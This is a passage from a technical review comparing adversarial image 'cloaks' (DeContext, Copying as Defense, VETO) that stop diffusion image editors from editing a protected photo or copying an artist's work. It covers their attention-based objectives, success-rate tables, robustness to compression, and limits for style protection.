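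The method failed when the instruction changed most of the scene, for example by moving a person to a mountain and adding a backpack. Shen and colleagues explain that the editor already makes little use of the reference image in such cases, so further reducing its attention to that image changes little.

### Copying as Defense

Abdel Magid and colleagues identify two further weaknesses in DeContext. In one full-body photograph, the face covered only 49 of the 1,024 reference tokens, so a program can lower the average attention to the reference mostly by suppressing attention to the background. Attention removed from the reference also shifts to the instruction and the canvas. If a canvas token gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction, 0.3 to the canvas and 0.4 to the reference, removing the reference's share raises the other two to 0.5 each, which gives the instruction more influence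 than before.

Their method does the opposite. It minimises the average of (1 − m_q)² over the canvas tokens, so that each gives nearly all its attention to the reference. The instruction loses its influence, and the editor returns a copy of its input, often degraded. Returning a copy does no harm when the goal is to prevent an edit, because the person using the editor already has the picture.

The calculation is faster because it needs only the first few blocks. A cloak for FLUX.1 Kontext took about 11 minutes, compared with 16 for DeContext. The next table gives the share of edits that succeeded with a budget of 12, across 50 pictures with 15 instructions each.

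| Cloak | FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | FLUX.1 Kontext, full body | FIBO Edit, portraits | FIBO Edit, full body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Raising the loss | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Copying as Defense | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

Copying as Defense did best in three of the four tests. In another comparison, Abdel Magid and colleagues either lowered or raised attention to the reference in the early blocks, keeping everything else the same. When they lowered it, 80.7% of full-body edits still succeeded, compared with 5.1% when they raised it.

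However, these cloaks are easy to see. Their LPIPS was between 0.31 and 0.39, about twice the average limits of 0.15 and 0.20 in the PATINA tests. Abdel Magid and colleagues also did not test whether the cloaks survive compression or purification.

### VETO

VETO makes the editor's use of the reference less selective. To copy an eye, a canvas token has to draw mainly on the part of the reference that shows the eye. If it draws equally on every part, it gets only a blend. VETO therefore maximises the entropy of the attention weights A between canvas and reference, in both directions:

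H = −Σ A·log A

Suppose a canvas token gives 0.4 of its attention to a reference with four tokens. Using natural logarithms, H is 0.37 if all of that attention goes to one reference token and 0.92 if it is spread evenly over the four. If the total rises to 0.8 and is still spread evenly, H is 1.29. The objective therefore rewards both wider and stronger attention to the reference, whereas DeContext weakens that attention.

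The owner can't know what instruction someone will use later, so VETO leaves the instruction empty and uses a noisy copy of the picture as the canvas. Making a cloak for FLUX.2 takes about 70 seconds on a data-centre processor.

Grebe and colleagues tested 300 edits. Half changed something within the original scene, and half put the subject in a new one. For each method and editor, they chose the budget that best balanced protection and visibility.

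| Editor and cloak | Budget | LPIPS | Success, same scene | Success, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, none | – | – | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| FLUX.2, DeContext | 32 | 0.21–0.23 | 20.7% | 42.0% |
| FLUX.2, VETO | 4 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| FIBO Edit, none | – | – | 67.3% | 48.7% |
| FIBO Edit, DeContext | 16 | 0.23–0.25 | 5.3% | 25.3% |
| FIBO Edit, VETO | 12 | 0.24–0.27 | 5.3% | 14.7% |

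The FLUX.2 result is impressive because the cloak is so faint. Human judges largely agreed with the automated scores on FLUX.2, but on FIBO Edit they judged 12.7% and 16.7% of the edits to VETO-cloaked pictures successful. DeContext did far better on FIBO Edit in this study than in the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable. Neither study compared VETO with Copying as Defense.

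The faint cloak for FLUX.2 is also fragile. After JPEG compression, edits of cloaked pictures succeeded 99% as often as edits of uncloaked ones. Grebe and colleagues made the cloak more robust by including random cropping, resizing, rotation and compression when computing it. With a budget of 8, the relative success rate fell to 49% after compression but was still 94% after purification with a diffusion model. A budget of 16 lowered these figures to 10% and 53% but made the cloak more visible, with an LPIPS of 0.42.

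### Other versions and closed editors

A VETO cloak computed for one version of FLUX.2 also worked unchanged on four others. The success rate of edits fell from 76.7% to 6.0% on the full-precision model and from 70.0% to 4.3% on a much smaller model from the same family. The cloak also worked on a faster version and on one adapted to a painter's style.

Grebe and colleagues also computed a single cloak for FLUX.2 and FIBO Edit together. With a budget of 12, 1.7% of edits still succeeded on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO Edit. This shows that one cloak can protect an image against two known editors, but not that it would work against an unknown one.

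DeContext, Copying as Defense and VETO all need the editor's weights, and their published tests cover only open models. Their effect on closed commercial editors is therefore unknown. Shen and colleagues leave to future work the problem of protecting images against models they can't inspect. Grebe and colleagues concentrate on open models because a company that runs an editor can refuse harmful requests, while someone running an editor at home can remove those checks. That argument is weaker for art, since a service that blocks violent or defamatory edits may still allow a request for a picture in an illustrator's style.

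### Blocking an edit is different from protecting a style

All three protections are meant to stop an editor from using one particular picture. Their main tests measure whether a person remains recognisable or whether the requested edit succeeds. Some of the VETO tests involve changing a picture's style, but an imitator wants to keep the style and change the subject. The CSD tests of personalisation measure how closely a new picture matches an artist's style, but none of these three studies does.

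The protections could still help when an imitator uploads a cloaked illustration and asks for a different scene in the same style. With Copying as Defense, the generator should return the original illustration instead of a new scene. With DeContext, it should produce the new scene without the artist's style. Neither prediction has been tested on art, and DeContext is weakest when the instruction changes the whole scene.

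A reference-based generator also needs only one picture, so a single uncloaked work may be enough for an imitator. Grebe and colleagues showed examples in which a cloak on one person's photograph disrupted an edit that combined it with an uncloaked photograph of someone else, but an imitator would have no reason to include the cloaked picture.

An imitator can also use the cloaked files to train a LoRA. This training normally uses no reference tokens, so a cloak computed to change the attention between reference and canvas may have little effect on it. An artist who wants protection from both kinds of copying would need a cloak designed for both, and none of these studies tests one.
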